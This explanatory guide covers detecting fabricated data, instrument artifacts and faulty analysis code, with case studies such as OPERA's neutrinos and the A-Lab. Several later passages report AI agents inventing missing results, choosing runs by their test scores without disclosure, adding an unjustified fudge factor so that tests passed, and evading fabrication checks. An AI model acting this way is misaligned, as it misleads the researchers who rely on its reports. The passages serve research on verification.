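Readers should be as wary of overly clean data as of odd data. Measurement adds scatter, often of a predictable size. If a graph's error bars show one standard deviation, about a third of the points should miss the true curve by more than the length of their bar. The chance that 20 independent points all fall within that distance is 0.683²⁰, or about 1 in 2,000.

There may also be an innocent explanation here. The error bars may be too long, or someone may have averaged neighbouring points, much as Claude smoothed a curve in Schwartz's project. Readers still need to know, because the graph then doesn't show what it appears to show. People tend to investigate outliers because they get in the way of a result, but they have little reason to recheck clean data that support it.

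### Testing averages without the raw data

When a paper gives only averages, simple arithmetic can still expose impossible ones. The GRIM test (short for granularity-related inconsistency of means) relies on whole-number answers adding up to a whole number. Suppose a paper reports an average of 3.47 from 20 people who each chose a whole number from 1 to 5. A total of 69 gives an average of 3.45, and a total of 70 gives 3.50. No whole-number total gives 3.47, so something in the report is wrong.

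In *The GRIM Test* (2017), Brown and Heathers looked at 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals and could apply the test to 71 of them. Of those, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible average, and 16 appeared to contain several.

The test works best on small samples. With 20 answers, only 20 of every 100 two-decimal values are possible, so the test would catch about 80% of averages made up at random. With 90 answers it would catch about 10%, and with 100 or more it would catch none. If each person's score is an average of five questions, 20 people supply 100 answers, so the test would catch none there either.

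A failed test doesn't prove fraud. If one of the 20 people skipped the question and the rest gave a total of 66, the average would be 66/19 = 3.47. The test also gives false alarms if people could choose half-points.

SPRITE, a related method, searches for whole sets of answers that would produce the reported figures. A program builds a sample with the right average, then shifts values up and down until the standard deviation matches too. Suppose 20 people answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and a paper reports an average of 1.50 and a standard deviation of 1.28. The only set of answers that fits is seventeen 1s, one 3 and two 5s. A standard deviation of 1.5 would be impossible with that average.

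The RDocumentation page for one such program, *rsprite2*, suggests using it to look for fabricated data, misreported figures and floor effects, where most people give the lowest possible answer. A strange reconstruction may therefore describe a real sample that a questionnaire measured badly. SPRITE also gives a false alarm if the paper misstates the scale or the number of people. When many samples fit the reported figures, the one SPRITE displays may not be the real one.

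### Last digits and balanced groups

The last digit of a fine measurement is usually close to random, so each digit should appear about equally often. People who invent numbers tend to favour some digits. The blog post on the GPT-4 trial reports that the second and third digits of two measurements weren't evenly distributed.

Genuine records fail the same test if someone rounds readings to the nearest 5 or the instrument has only a few settings. Converting units can have the same effect. If a clinic records heights in whole inches and converts them to whole centimetres, everyone from 63 to 74 inches tall has a recorded height ending in 0, 3, 5 or 8.

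Carlisle's test checks whether the groups in a randomised trial were too similar or too different at the start. Suppose a trial has two groups of 50 patients, and their ages have a standard deviation of 10 years. The difference between the average ages then has a standard error of 2 years, so random allocation would bring the averages within 0.1 years of each other only about 4% of the time. One such match is weak evidence of a problem, but equally close matches on five independent characteristics would happen by chance in only about one in 10 million trials.

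To apply the test, a checker calculates a p-value for each characteristic and combines these into one for the whole trial. Each characteristic's p-value is the chance that random allocation alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one reported. A combined result near 0 means the groups are suspiciously different, and one near 1 means they are suspiciously alike. Barnett explains in *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables* (2022) that people who fabricate trials often make the groups too alike because they want reviewers to see them as comparable.

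Carlisle applied the test to 5,087 published trials in *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017). At a threshold of 1 in 10,000, it flagged 8 of the 72 trials that journals had already retracted, seven of them by one author. It also flagged 82 of the other 5,015, far more than chance would produce, but Carlisle lists unintentional errors and poor methods, as well as fraud, among the possible causes.

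Tausk (2022), in *On the incorrect use of Carlisle's method for dichotomous variables*, describes several conditions that cause false alarms:

- **Related characteristics.** A group that happens to be taller will usually be heavier too, so counting height and weight as separate coincidences exaggerates the evidence.
- **Deliberate balancing.** Researchers sometimes allocate patients so that the groups match on age or sex, which makes them more alike than simple chance would.
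- **Yes-or-no characteristics.** If a condition affects 5% of patients and each group has 100, the groups will often have 4 and 5 cases, or 5 and 5. A standard test then gives a p-value of exactly 1, and about 38% of honest comparisons look suspiciously similar.
- **Many tests.** Someone who checks thousands of trials will find some extreme results by chance.

Rounding can also mislead a checker, because two different averages can round to the same number. Bolland, Gamble and colleagues (2019), in *Rounding, but not randomisation method, non-normality, or correlation, affected baseline p-value distributions*, found that rounding distorted the distribution of baseline p-values but correlation did not. This need not contradict Tausk, because correlation doesn't change the distribution of each separate p-value. It causes errors only when a checker combines the p-values as if they were independent.

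### What newer models do

The signs found in the 2023 data were still appearing in AI-generated data at least a year later. In November 2024, Taloni, Coco and colleagues had GPT-4o produce 12 data sets for fictional eye studies (*Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets*, 2025). Of 304 statistical tests on these data sets, 103 (34%) found signs of fabrication. Mismatched names, weekend visits and very weak correlations between variables each came up 12 times.

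They then gave a customised version of the model detailed instructions for avoiding such marks. It produced 12 data sets, and only 14 of the 304 tests run on them (5%) found any marks. Four of the data sets passed as authentic. Someone who knows the tests can therefore get a model to evade most of them.

Huang, Peng and Qu (2026), in *TAB-AUDIT*, studied tables of results in papers about language-processing software. They had GPT-4o write nearly a thousand papers with invented results and compared the tables with those in real papers. The invented tables were too regular, with more repeated values and more columns that rose or fell steadily. Three doctoral students who judged 50 tables did only moderately better than guessing.

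A program that Huang and colleagues trained on such features caught 93% of the GPT-4o papers and wrongly flagged about 5% of the human ones. With the same setting, it caught 22% of papers by the newer GPT-5.2. Part of the drop may have come from testing the program on papers from a model it hadn't been trained on, so retraining might help. At the lower detection rate, if 10 of 1,000 papers were fabricated, the program would flag about two of them along with about 50 genuine papers.

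Today's models are even stronger, so the absence of these signs is only weak evidence that someone measured the data. Records outside the data set are harder to fake. According to the blog post, an invented trial would have no entry in a study registry and no backup data for investigators to examine. A reader can ask for the registry entry, the backup data or the instrument's original files.

### Values that a model filled in

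Invented values can also enter a result without anyone intending to deceive. Biologists use generative models to fill in missing measurements and to create artificial control groups. *Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology* (Burger, 2026) considers how dangerous an invented detail is in different uses of these models. If a model proposes a protein that doesn't work, a laboratory test will reveal it, but if the model's output replaces a measurement, any invented detail becomes part of the evidence.

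Burger told Öz (2026), in *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist*, that the usual problem is real data that a model has distorted somewhere in a long chain of processing. An investigator without a deep understanding of how the model worked may not notice the distortion.

A simplified example shows how filling gaps in data can create an effect. Suppose gene A is measured in 1,000 cells but gene B in only 100. In those 100 cells the two genes have a correlation of 0.1, about one standard error from zero, which could easily be chance. A model fits a line to this weak relation and uses it to predict gene B in the other 900 cells. Because the predictions lie exactly on the line, the correlation across all 1,000 cells rises to 0.30, about ten standard errors from zero.

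A more sophisticated model would add realistic scatter to its predictions, so the correlation would stay near 0.1 and the plot would look natural. But an analyst who counted all 1,000 cells as measured would still place the correlation about three standard errors from zero, although nobody had collected new information about gene B.

This risk is greatest where measurements are sparse. *From descriptive to generative*, a 2026 review of methods that map gene activity across a tissue, warns that filled-in signals can reflect the measuring process as well as the biology and need independent validation. The harm depends on how the data are used. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* tested synthetic versions of 12 large health data sets. Hallucinations could be very common, but they mostly didn't make the data less useful for training programs that predict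 patients' outcomes. A program can still predict well after training on many unrealistic records if the main patterns are right, but a claim about two particular genes may depend entirely on the invented values.

Burger sees less danger in generating comparison data that contain no effect. If the model makes these data too varied, real effects become harder to detect, but false ones don't appear. That holds only if the generated data aren't biased. Artificial controls that vary less than real ones would make ordinary differences look significant.

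The most direct check is to find out which values a model filled in and repeat the analysis without them. In the gene example, this brings back the correlation of 0.1 in 100 cells. A checker can also hide some real measurements, have the model fill them in and compare its values with the real ones. If the model can't recover values that someone did measure, there is little reason to trust its guesses about the rest.

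## Telling an instrument artifact from a discovery

An artifact is a signal that comes from the instrument, the handling of the sample or the processing of the data rather than the thing under study. Tests for invented data won't reveal an artifact, because the measurements are real. To recognize one, a checker has to know how the apparatus works and what else could produce the same signal.

### Testing a striking signal

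Someone who knows an apparatus starts by listing other possible causes of a signal, such as a faulty cable, a dirty sample or a machine running next door. They then try to make the signal appear, disappear or change:

1. Run a blank, which is the whole measurement without the sample. A signal that remains must have another source.
2. Measure something whose result is already known.
3. Swap or re-measure the components one at a time. An artifact often follows one part.
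4. Change something that shouldn't matter, such as the time of day.
5. Inject a fake signal of known size and timing, and see whether the system records it correctly.
6. Repeat the measurement with an instrument that works on a different principle.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), the philosopher Ian Hacking gave two reasons to trust an image from a microscope. Biologists can intervene, for example by staining a cell, and see the change they predicted. They also see the same pattern of dots in cells through light, fluorescence and electron microscopes. If the dots were artifacts, unrelated physical processes would all have to produce the same false pattern.

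Often only one kind of instrument is available, and experimenters cannot manipulate some objects, such as stars. The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin therefore listed further strategies. A new spectrometer should reproduce the known spectrum of hydrogen. It should also show expected artifacts, such as the spectrum of the oil when a sample sits in oil. Sometimes the result itself is the best argument that it is not an artifact. Galileo's crude telescope might have produced false spots of light near Jupiter, but it was unlikely to produce spots that moved like a small planetary system.

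Franklin also includes statistical arguments. In the 1960s, particle physicists usually accepted a bump in a graph as a new particle if it stood three standard deviations above the background. Chance produces a deviation that large in 0.27% of points, or about three in every 1,000. Physicists were plotting so many graphs that they raised the threshold to four standard deviations, which chance produces about once in 16,000 points.

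According to the encyclopedia entry, no strategy or combination of strategies guarantees a correct result. People may also stop looking for errors too soon. Einstein and the physicist Wander de Haas stopped looking when their value for a magnetic property of the electron matched their theory. Later measurements converged on a different value.

### Neutrinos that seemed to beat light

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, had travelled faster than light. They had gone about 730 kilometres, from the CERN laboratory near Geneva to a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, and had arrived about 60 nanoseconds early. Light would take about 2.44 million nanoseconds, so the neutrinos' excess speed was

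60 / 2,440,000 ≈ 0.000025, or 25 parts in a million.

A supernova that astronomers saw in 1987 had already provided a test of this. Its light had travelled for about 168,000 years, so neutrinos with the same excess speed would have arrived 168,000 × 0.000025 ≈ 4 years before the light. They arrived within hours of it. This was a good reason to suspect OPERA's timing, but it wasn't decisive, because OPERA's neutrinos had over a thousand times the energy of the supernova's, and the excess speed might have increased with energy.

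According to the corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011), a satellite receiver on the surface sent time signals to the underground clock through 8.3 kilometres of optical fibre. The team had measured the delay in 2006 and 2007 as 40,996 nanoseconds and corrected for it. In December 2011 they measured it again and got 73 nanoseconds more.

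They measured the delay without carrying a clock underground. Suppose the unknown delay is A and the delay along a second fibre is B. When a signal is sent down both routes, the difference in arrival times at the far end is A − B. When it is sent down the first and back up the second, the round trip takes A + B. Half the sum of the two measurements is A.

By mid-February 2012 the OPERA team had traced the extra delay to a badly connected cable. Too little light was reaching a converter, so its slow electronics took longer to register each pulse. This made the underground clock run late and the neutrinos seem early. Reconnecting the cable restored the old delay, and deliberately screwing the connector in wrongly brought back about 74 nanoseconds of extra delay.

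The team also injected artificial pulses into the detector's electronics one millisecond apart. Each recorded interval was 0.124 nanoseconds too long because the clock ran slightly fast. The error grew to as much as 74 nanoseconds before the clock reset, which it did every 0.6 seconds. This made neutrinos seem late and hid part of the cable's effect. Correcting only for the cable would have turned a 60-nanosecond lead into a lag of about 13 nanoseconds. With both corrections, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, a lead smaller than the measurement's uncertainty.

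A second instrument showed when the cable fault began. In *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012) used cosmic-ray particles called muons that had crossed both OPERA and LVD, a detector about 160 metres away. Individual time differences varied by about 74 nanoseconds, but 306 muons were enough to reveal a shift of 73 ± 9 nanoseconds between August 2008 and December 2011. That period included all the neutrino data, and evidence of the fault had been building up for three years before anyone looked for it.

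The first repeat of the experiment had not exposed the error. CERN originally sent protons in bursts of 10.5 microseconds, so the team couldn't tell when any one neutrino had set out and had to compare the shapes of whole bursts. In late 2011 CERN sent much shorter bunches, which let the team time each neutrino separately. This addressed doubts about the statistics, but *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (2013) points out that the cable was still badly connected. The team repeated the test in 2012 with better timing, and *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012) gives a difference from light's travel time of only 0.6 nanoseconds, with an uncertainty of about 3 nanoseconds.

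### Radio bursts from a microwave oven

For years, the Parkes radio telescope in Australia picked up brief signals that astronomers called perytons. Their high frequencies arrived before their low ones, as happens when a radio pulse crosses the gas between the stars. This made them look like fast radio bursts, which seemed to come from far outside our galaxy. The resemblance cast doubt on the first fast radio burst reported.

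Several clues suggested that the source was on the ground. The signals appeared in all 13 of the telescope's beams at once, although the beams point at different patches of sky. The 25 perytons in earlier papers had all arrived during office hours, mostly on weekdays.

Petroff, Keane and colleagues (2015) describe finding the cause in *Identifying the source of perytons at the Parkes radio telescope*. In December 2014 the observatory installed a monitor for radio interference. Three perytons appeared during one week in January, and each time the monitor recorded emission at 2.3 to 2.5 gigahertz, a range used by microwave ovens and wireless internet. A telescope in India was pointed at the same part of the sky during one of the three and detected nothing.

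But the monitor also recorded hundreds of bursts in that range when no peryton appeared, so ordinary oven use couldn't be the whole explanation. The team heated mugs of water in the site's ovens at high and low power. They saw one peryton in the first round of tests, possibly from an oven that someone else was using. In the second round they pointed the telescope where perytons had been most common, and saw none.

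On 17 March they opened the oven door before the heating had finished. Three bright perytons appeared, each at the moment the door opened. Opening the door early produced perytons about half the time, and it also worked with another oven. Nearly all the older perytons of the main type had occurred when the telescope's receiver had a clear line of sight to the staff kitchen.

Some evidence remained puzzling. In June 1998 the telescope had recorded 16 perytons in seven minutes, many of them 22 seconds apart. The kitchen oven switches its power on and off every 22 seconds at reduced settings, but the team couldn't reproduce perytons by running it at those settings with the door closed.

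Finding the artifact did not discredit fast radio bursts. Petroff and colleagues showed that the site's ovens couldn't have caused the first burst. Real bursts also follow the expected delay between frequencies precisely, while perytons follow it only roughly. A checker who had dismissed every signal resembling a peryton would have rejected a real discovery.

### The A-Lab's 43 materials

In November 2023 a team from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Google DeepMind reported that a robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new inorganic materials in 17 days. With some human help the total rose to 43. Robots mixed and heated powders and measured them with X-rays, and AI programs chose the recipes and interpreted the results.

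Layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays at angles that depend on their spacing, so each structure produces its own pattern of peaks. To identify a powder, a program adjusts a model of a crystal until the calculated pattern matches the measured one, a process called Rietveld refinement. A good match doesn't prove the model is right, because another crystal or a mixture may match equally well.

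The chemist Robert Palgrave of University College London raised concerns online soon after publication, then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton on a full analysis. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that none of the 43 materials was new. They found at least one of four shortfalls in 35 of the 36 syntheses that the A-Lab had classed as full successes.

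| Shortfall | Syntheses affected (of 36) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A very poor fit, often missing strong peaks | 18 | KMn₃O₆ |
| A fit to a different structure from the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄ |
| No evidence that the atoms were arranged in the predicted order | 24 | MgTi₂NiO₆ |
| A compound that chemists had already reported | 3 | MgTi₄(PO₄)₆ |

The most common shortfall is a failure to account for disorder. In the predicted crystals, each element has its own positions, but in many real crystals two elements share positions at random. If chemists already know the disordered version, a claim to have made a new compound needs evidence that its elements are ordered. Leeman and colleagues thought two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds.

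For Mg₃NiO₄, the X-ray pattern could settle the matter. Ordered magnesium and nickel atoms would produce an extra peak near 21.1°, and the measured pattern had none. The size of the crystal's repeating unit also fitted a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide. This unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, and in a mixture the width changes roughly in proportion to the composition. The A-Lab's figure was 4.203, which puts nickel's share of the metal atoms at

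(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26.

That is about a quarter, as the formula requires. The robots had combined the elements in the right proportions, but chemists had already studied such mixtures for years.

X-rays couldn't show whether the A-Lab had made the ordered or the disordered version of a compound of lead, tin and antimony. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony 51, so they scatter X-rays almost identically, and the two versions give nearly the same pattern. Chemists had described the disordered version in the 1980s. Leeman and colleagues preferred it as the simpler explanation, but identifying the version would take another technique.

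Their analysis also had weaknesses. They worked from digitised images of the published graphs, not the original data or the powders, and they did not claim their fits were definitive. But a missing peak or a better match to a known compound is evidence a reader can check.

Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University who wasn't involved, pointed out a simpler clue in Chemistry World (2024): many of the A-Lab's supposedly different products had identical X-ray patterns. Someone could have noticed this by comparing the patterns side by side, before doing any refinement.

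Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with more data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He agreed that a person could refine the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

In January 2026 the journal published an *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote that they had meant materials "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They re-analysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes, while the other four were inconclusive. They also removed one compound that the A-Lab's training data had included by mistake. Referees reviewed the new analysis.

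The correction to Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) changed "novel" to "inorganic" in the title, which is now *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if the product is an ordered or partly disordered version of the target. It acknowledges that many samples contained prominent by-products and that other researchers had already reported the same or similar compositions for many targets.

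The correction therefore drops the claim that made the paper famous but maintains that the A-Lab usually made its target materials. The new analysis supports that narrower claim better than the original did. For each of the 36 successes, the team checked whether known alternatives could explain the pattern and found a satisfactory fit only when they included the target.

### Listing every explanation that fits

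Members of the A-Lab team have since built software that looks for alternatives automatically. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches combinations of up to five known crystals, refines the promising ones and reports all that fit well.

The first test of Dara used 20 mixtures of known powders. With eight-minute X-ray scans, Dara identified all 20 correctly, while a widely used commercial program identified 18. With two-minute scans, Dara identified 18 and the commercial program 16.

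They then tried 20 products of real reactions, for which nobody had a certain answer. Dara accounted for all the peaks in 15 patterns, a human expert in 16 and the commercial program in 7. This comparison is less convincing than the first because accounting for every peak doesn't prove that an identification is correct, and the expert had seen Dara's suggestions.

For a sample containing six elements, Dara found four explanations that fitted almost equally well. All four included the same two main ingredients but differed on the third, which might have been quartz or any of several cobalt compounds. A program that reported only the best fit would have hidden this uncertainty. Measuring which elements occur together in the grains could help resolve it.

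Dara still lacks some of a chemist's background knowledge. It sometimes suggests that a powder contains lithium or sodium metal, because these have simple patterns that are easy to match. A chemist would reject this at once, since both metals react quickly in air. Fei and colleagues suggest using a language model to filter out implausible answers. Dara also can't identify a crystal that is missing from its database.

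### What a written procedure can cover

The table shows which parts of these catches someone could write down for a machine and which depended on knowing the apparatus or the material.

| Catch | What a procedure could specify | What took further knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| OPERA's cable | Re-measure every delay before announcing a result | Working out why a weak light signal arrives late |
| OPERA's clock | Inject pulses at known intervals | Continuing to search after finding the cable fault |
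| Parkes perytons | Compare each signal with the time of day and an interference monitor | Thinking of the oven door |
| A-Lab's disordered compounds | Fit known alternatives; look for the peaks that order would add | Knowing which elements can share positions |
| Dara's sodium metal | Reject substances that can't survive in air | Knowing how someone made and stored the sample |

Most of these checks are easy to write down now that someone has found the fault. An automated laboratory could run many of them more regularly than people do, because people find blanks and test pulses tedious. Listing the checks in advance is harder. The Parkes team's early tests covered three ovens, two power settings and various heating times, but missed the cause because the ovens were left to finish normally. The team needed to consider that people in a hurry open the door before the microwave stops.

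The sociologist Harry Collins used the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that people use but can't fully put into words. In the early 1970s he studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of gas laser. None succeeded from written accounts alone, and every successful team had personal contact with people who had already built one. In Dairaghi's *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, the MIT materials scientist Basita Das similarly says of automated chemistry that much of the intuition that goes into making a material "is not captured".

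Collins also described what he called the experimenters' regress. Scientists judge a detector by whether it gives the right result, but for a new phenomenon they may need a working detector to learn what the right result is. Franklin's answer is calibration, which tests the detector on a known signal. This works only if that signal resembles the new one in the ways that matter. *Allan Franklin's Transcendental Physics* more broadly questions whether Franklin's tidy reconstructions match what experimenters actually do. The cases here support both views, since standard checks exposed OPERA's faults but choosing the right test at Parkes took several attempts.

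An AI system that receives only a data file can't notice a loose connector or a kitchen near the telescope. Agents sometimes leave out an instrument's calibration even when the brief includes a simulated instrument, as You and colleagues found. A reader should ask for the blank runs, the calibration records and a log of what else was happening around the instrument. If nobody ran a blank, someone has to go back to the laboratory and run one, because the AI system can't reconstruct it from the data.

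## Reading the code behind a result

An AI system can usually supply the program that turned the data into a result, though it can't supply a blank that nobody ran. A program that runs without an error may still calculate the wrong thing. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026) examined simulation files that three language models had written to match a requested physics problem. Of the files that ran, between 41% and 60%, depending on the model, described a different problem from the one requested. The main faults were wrong coefficients and boundary conditions. In a second test with newer models, the share was 68% for GPT-6 Sol and 30% for GPT-6.1 Terra.

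### What to read first

Few readers have time to check every line, so it helps to know where silent errors tend to be. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 72 data-analysis projects by graduate students. The AI reviewers, which could read and run the code, reported many bugs that the human reviewers had not raised. Some projects loaded a time series in reverse order or silently dropped observations. Others treated market data as having 365 days a year instead of about 252 trading days. A few scored their model on simulated data instead of the real data. Lee and colleagues individually verified only selected cases, so their list is a better guide to where bugs occur than to how common they are.

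The table follows the data through a typical program.

| Part of the program | What can go wrong | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Loading and exclusions | The program skips a file or drops incomplete records | Count the rows before and after each step, and ask for the reason behind each exclusion |
| Joins, which match two tables by a shared ID | Repeated IDs duplicate rows, and unmatched ones disappear | Compare the row counts and look for duplicates |
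| Unit conversions | The program converts a value twice or not at all | Follow one value by hand from the raw file to the result |
| Hard-coded constants | Someone typed in a number that the program should calculate | Ask where each number comes from |
| Ignored errors | A step fails, and the program carries on with a zero or an old value | Search for the commands that catch errors and read what follows them |
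| Fitted corrections | Someone adjusted a number until a test passed | Ask what the number means in the theory |

Mistakes in joins are easy to overlook because the code still runs without an error. Suppose a study has 1,000 patients, and 50 of them appear twice in a table of laboratory results. Joining the tables produces 1,050 rows, and every later average counts those 50 patients twice.

The tests that come with a program need reading too. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (Zhou, 2026) lists problems that arose while AI agents were writing tools to analyse X-ray data. In one case, the test files contained hard-coded scientific results that were described as coming from real data. A trusted routine written by a person was also wrong, because it left out one of the telescope's three detectors and added uncertainties where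 it should have added their squares.

Agents can also accept a program that fails without an error message. *PRBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can reproduce physics papers, describes scripts that ran to completion but produced no output. Agents almost never traced such anomalies to their causes, and in the worst cases they made up the missing results.

### Data leakage

A machine-learning program learns patterns from training data, and researchers then score it on test data it hasn't seen. Data leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches training, or when the program has other information it wouldn't have in real use. The score then makes the program look better than it is.

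The order of two lines of code can make random data seem predictive. Suppose a file has 1,000 columns of random numbers for 100 patients. By chance, the best column will typically have a correlation of about 0.33 with whether the patients recovered. If the program picks that column using all 100 patients and then sets 20 aside for testing, the column will seem to predict recovery in those 20. If the program sets the 20 aside first and picks the column using the other 80, the correlation among the 20 will average zero, as it should for random numbers.

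Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe eight types of leakage in three groups. The example above belongs to the first group, in which the program doesn't keep the training and test data properly apart. In the second, the program uses information it shouldn't, as in a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. In the third, the test data don't represent the cases that the claim is about. In one study, the claim was about predicting gene mutations in new patients, but the same patients appeared in both the training and test data.

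Kapoor and Narayanan found reviews reporting leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. They consider the published count a lower bound, partly because most of the reviews didn't check the papers' code.

They also reviewed the code of 12 papers on predicting civil wars. Four had errors, the same four that claimed complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. In three of them, the researchers had filled in missing values incorrectly, for example by using the training and test data together. Correcting the errors removed almost all of the complex models' advantage. According to the Princeton page, nobody could have caught any of these errors by reading the papers.

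### Choosing the best run afterwards

Leakage can also happen when someone runs many versions of a program and reports the one with the best test score. Suppose 20 versions are all 70% accurate and make unrelated errors. If each is scored on 100 test cases, the best will typically get about 78%. The code for that version may contain no mistakes, so a reader also needs the log of the other 19 runs.

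In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for this fault in two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They gave each system five finished runs to choose from. At first, the runs that did best in training also did best on the test. They then swapped the test scores so that the worst run in training had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that run before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

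In another experiment, Luo and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test data, so an honest method should score at most about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of 20 runs. In several runs, including these three, it had used only part of the data or made up new data, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. The models behind both systems are now out of date, but a stronger model could make the same biased choice if the system still let it see the test scores.

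Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to judge whether projects contained such faults. With only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the code and logs as well, it was right 74% of the time, though it still flagged 30% of the sound projects.

### The factor of 0.27

A program can also pass its tests because someone has tuned it to pass. *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes one case in detail. Nguyen, a cosmologist, supervised Anthropic's Claude Code over 12 working days and 57 sessions while it wrote CLAX-PT, a program of about 2,100 lines that predicts how galaxies cluster. Reference tests compared CLAX-PT's output with values from CLASS-PT, an established program trusted to give the right answers.

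Nguyen documented 15 problems. The agent fixed ten by itself, mostly by comparing intermediate values with the reference and correcting whatever differed. It fixed two others sooner because Nguyen noticed that some magnitudes were wrong. The agent had been comparing the shapes of curves, and a constant factor changes a curve's height but not its shape. The other three problems needed a physicist's judgement.

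The first of these took up 33 sessions. Sound waves in the early universe left small wiggles in the pattern of galaxy clustering, and the motion of matter has since blurred them. In maps based on redshift, the blurring depends on direction, because motion along the line of sight also shifts a galaxy's apparent distance. The agent had chosen a design that assumed equal blurring in every direction. It kept adjusting coefficients, but each fix improved one curve and made another worse, with errors of 8% to 86%. When Nguyen asked it to reconsider the design, it defended its choice. After he told it that the blurring depended on direction, it rebuilt the calculation in one session, and the errors fell to 1–2%.

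Two of the nine output curves still narrowly failed. The agent multiplied one term by a new number, α, and searched for the value between 0 and 1 that gave the smallest errors. With α = 0.27, all nine curves came within 1% of the reference and every test passed. But α was a fudge factor, a number with no meaning in the theory that is adjusted until results agree. Nguyen's written rules had banned fudge factors from the start, but the agent treated α as a free parameter in an existing formula.

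Nguyen asked what α corresponded to in the theory, or whether the agent had copied it from CLASS-PT. The agent confirmed that it came from neither. Setting α to zero also pushed errors above 1% in curves that had passed long before α was added, which showed that α was compensating for a fault elsewhere. One part of the calculation still assumed equal blurring in every direction. Correcting this took three lines of code and made α, which had been in use for 50 minutes, unnecessary. All nine curves then passed with nothing tuned.

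Testing away from the point where someone tuned a number can expose this kind of error. Similarly, the program that used y + y instead of y × y passes at y = 2 but fails at y = 3. In Nguyen's formula, the quantity that controls the blurring is (1 + f)² times larger along the line of sight than across it, where f is the rate at which cosmic structure grows. At the redshift used for tuning, f is about 0.72 and the ratio is about 3.0. At a redshift of 1, when the universe was younger, f is about 0.88 and the ratio is about 3.5, a change that a fixed value of 0.27 can't account for.

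The new test point has to be far enough away. If f rose only from 0.72 to 0.73, the ratio would change by about 1%, and a test that allows 1% errors could easily miss the effect. Nguyen had required tests with different cosmological parameters from the beginning, but something else caught the factor. He recommends running such tests and also automatically setting every tuned number to an extreme value before accepting new code.

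Nguyen is careful about how far the case generalises, since it covers one project, one kind of agent and one supervisor, who stepped in only when the agent was stuck. We therefore can't tell from the study how often a supervisor's intuition would have been wrong. The development log didn't record who had proposed each fix, so the division of credit relies partly on Nguyen's memory. The paper's text and appendix are also inconsistent about one of the two problems he helped to speed up. The account of α is still convincing because anyone can check that the theory contains no such number.

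A newer model made a similar mistake when checking code. *Solver to System* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 approved a wave simulation program that contained a spurious force and violated conservation laws, after judging that the saved values were close enough to the expected ones.

### Generic checks and misplaced confidence

People also stop checking too early when the tests pass. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functions.

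Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts. In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Nearly everyone had done some extra checking, but in 23 attempts it was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work.

One task was to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning an example without a refund would not expose the defect, but entering a $50 charge and a $50 refund would, because the balance should be zero and the program would return $50. In 35 attempts, participants ran a test that could expose the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise what the output meant.

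After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. Their success rate with hidden defects then rose from 28% to 51%, although they were no more likely to do extra checks. Dissanayake and colleagues attribute the improvement to participants choosing better checks and interpreting the results better. Practice may also have helped, and the defects varied greatly in difficulty. Participants fixed one in 8% of attempts and another in 75%. The tasks were much shorter than a real analysis, where finding the right test is probably harder.

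### What the code and the output each reveal

Reading code is most useful when all the outputs agree on a wrong answer. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) planted errors in the results of small scientific programs. An automatic check compared each report with its results file and run log. It caught all 49 errors that created a mismatch between them, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared in all three. A language model that also had the code flagged 23 of those 25, and 21 of its objections were sound. It usually worked out from the code what the program should have produced, and in one case it got 1 where the report had 1,000.

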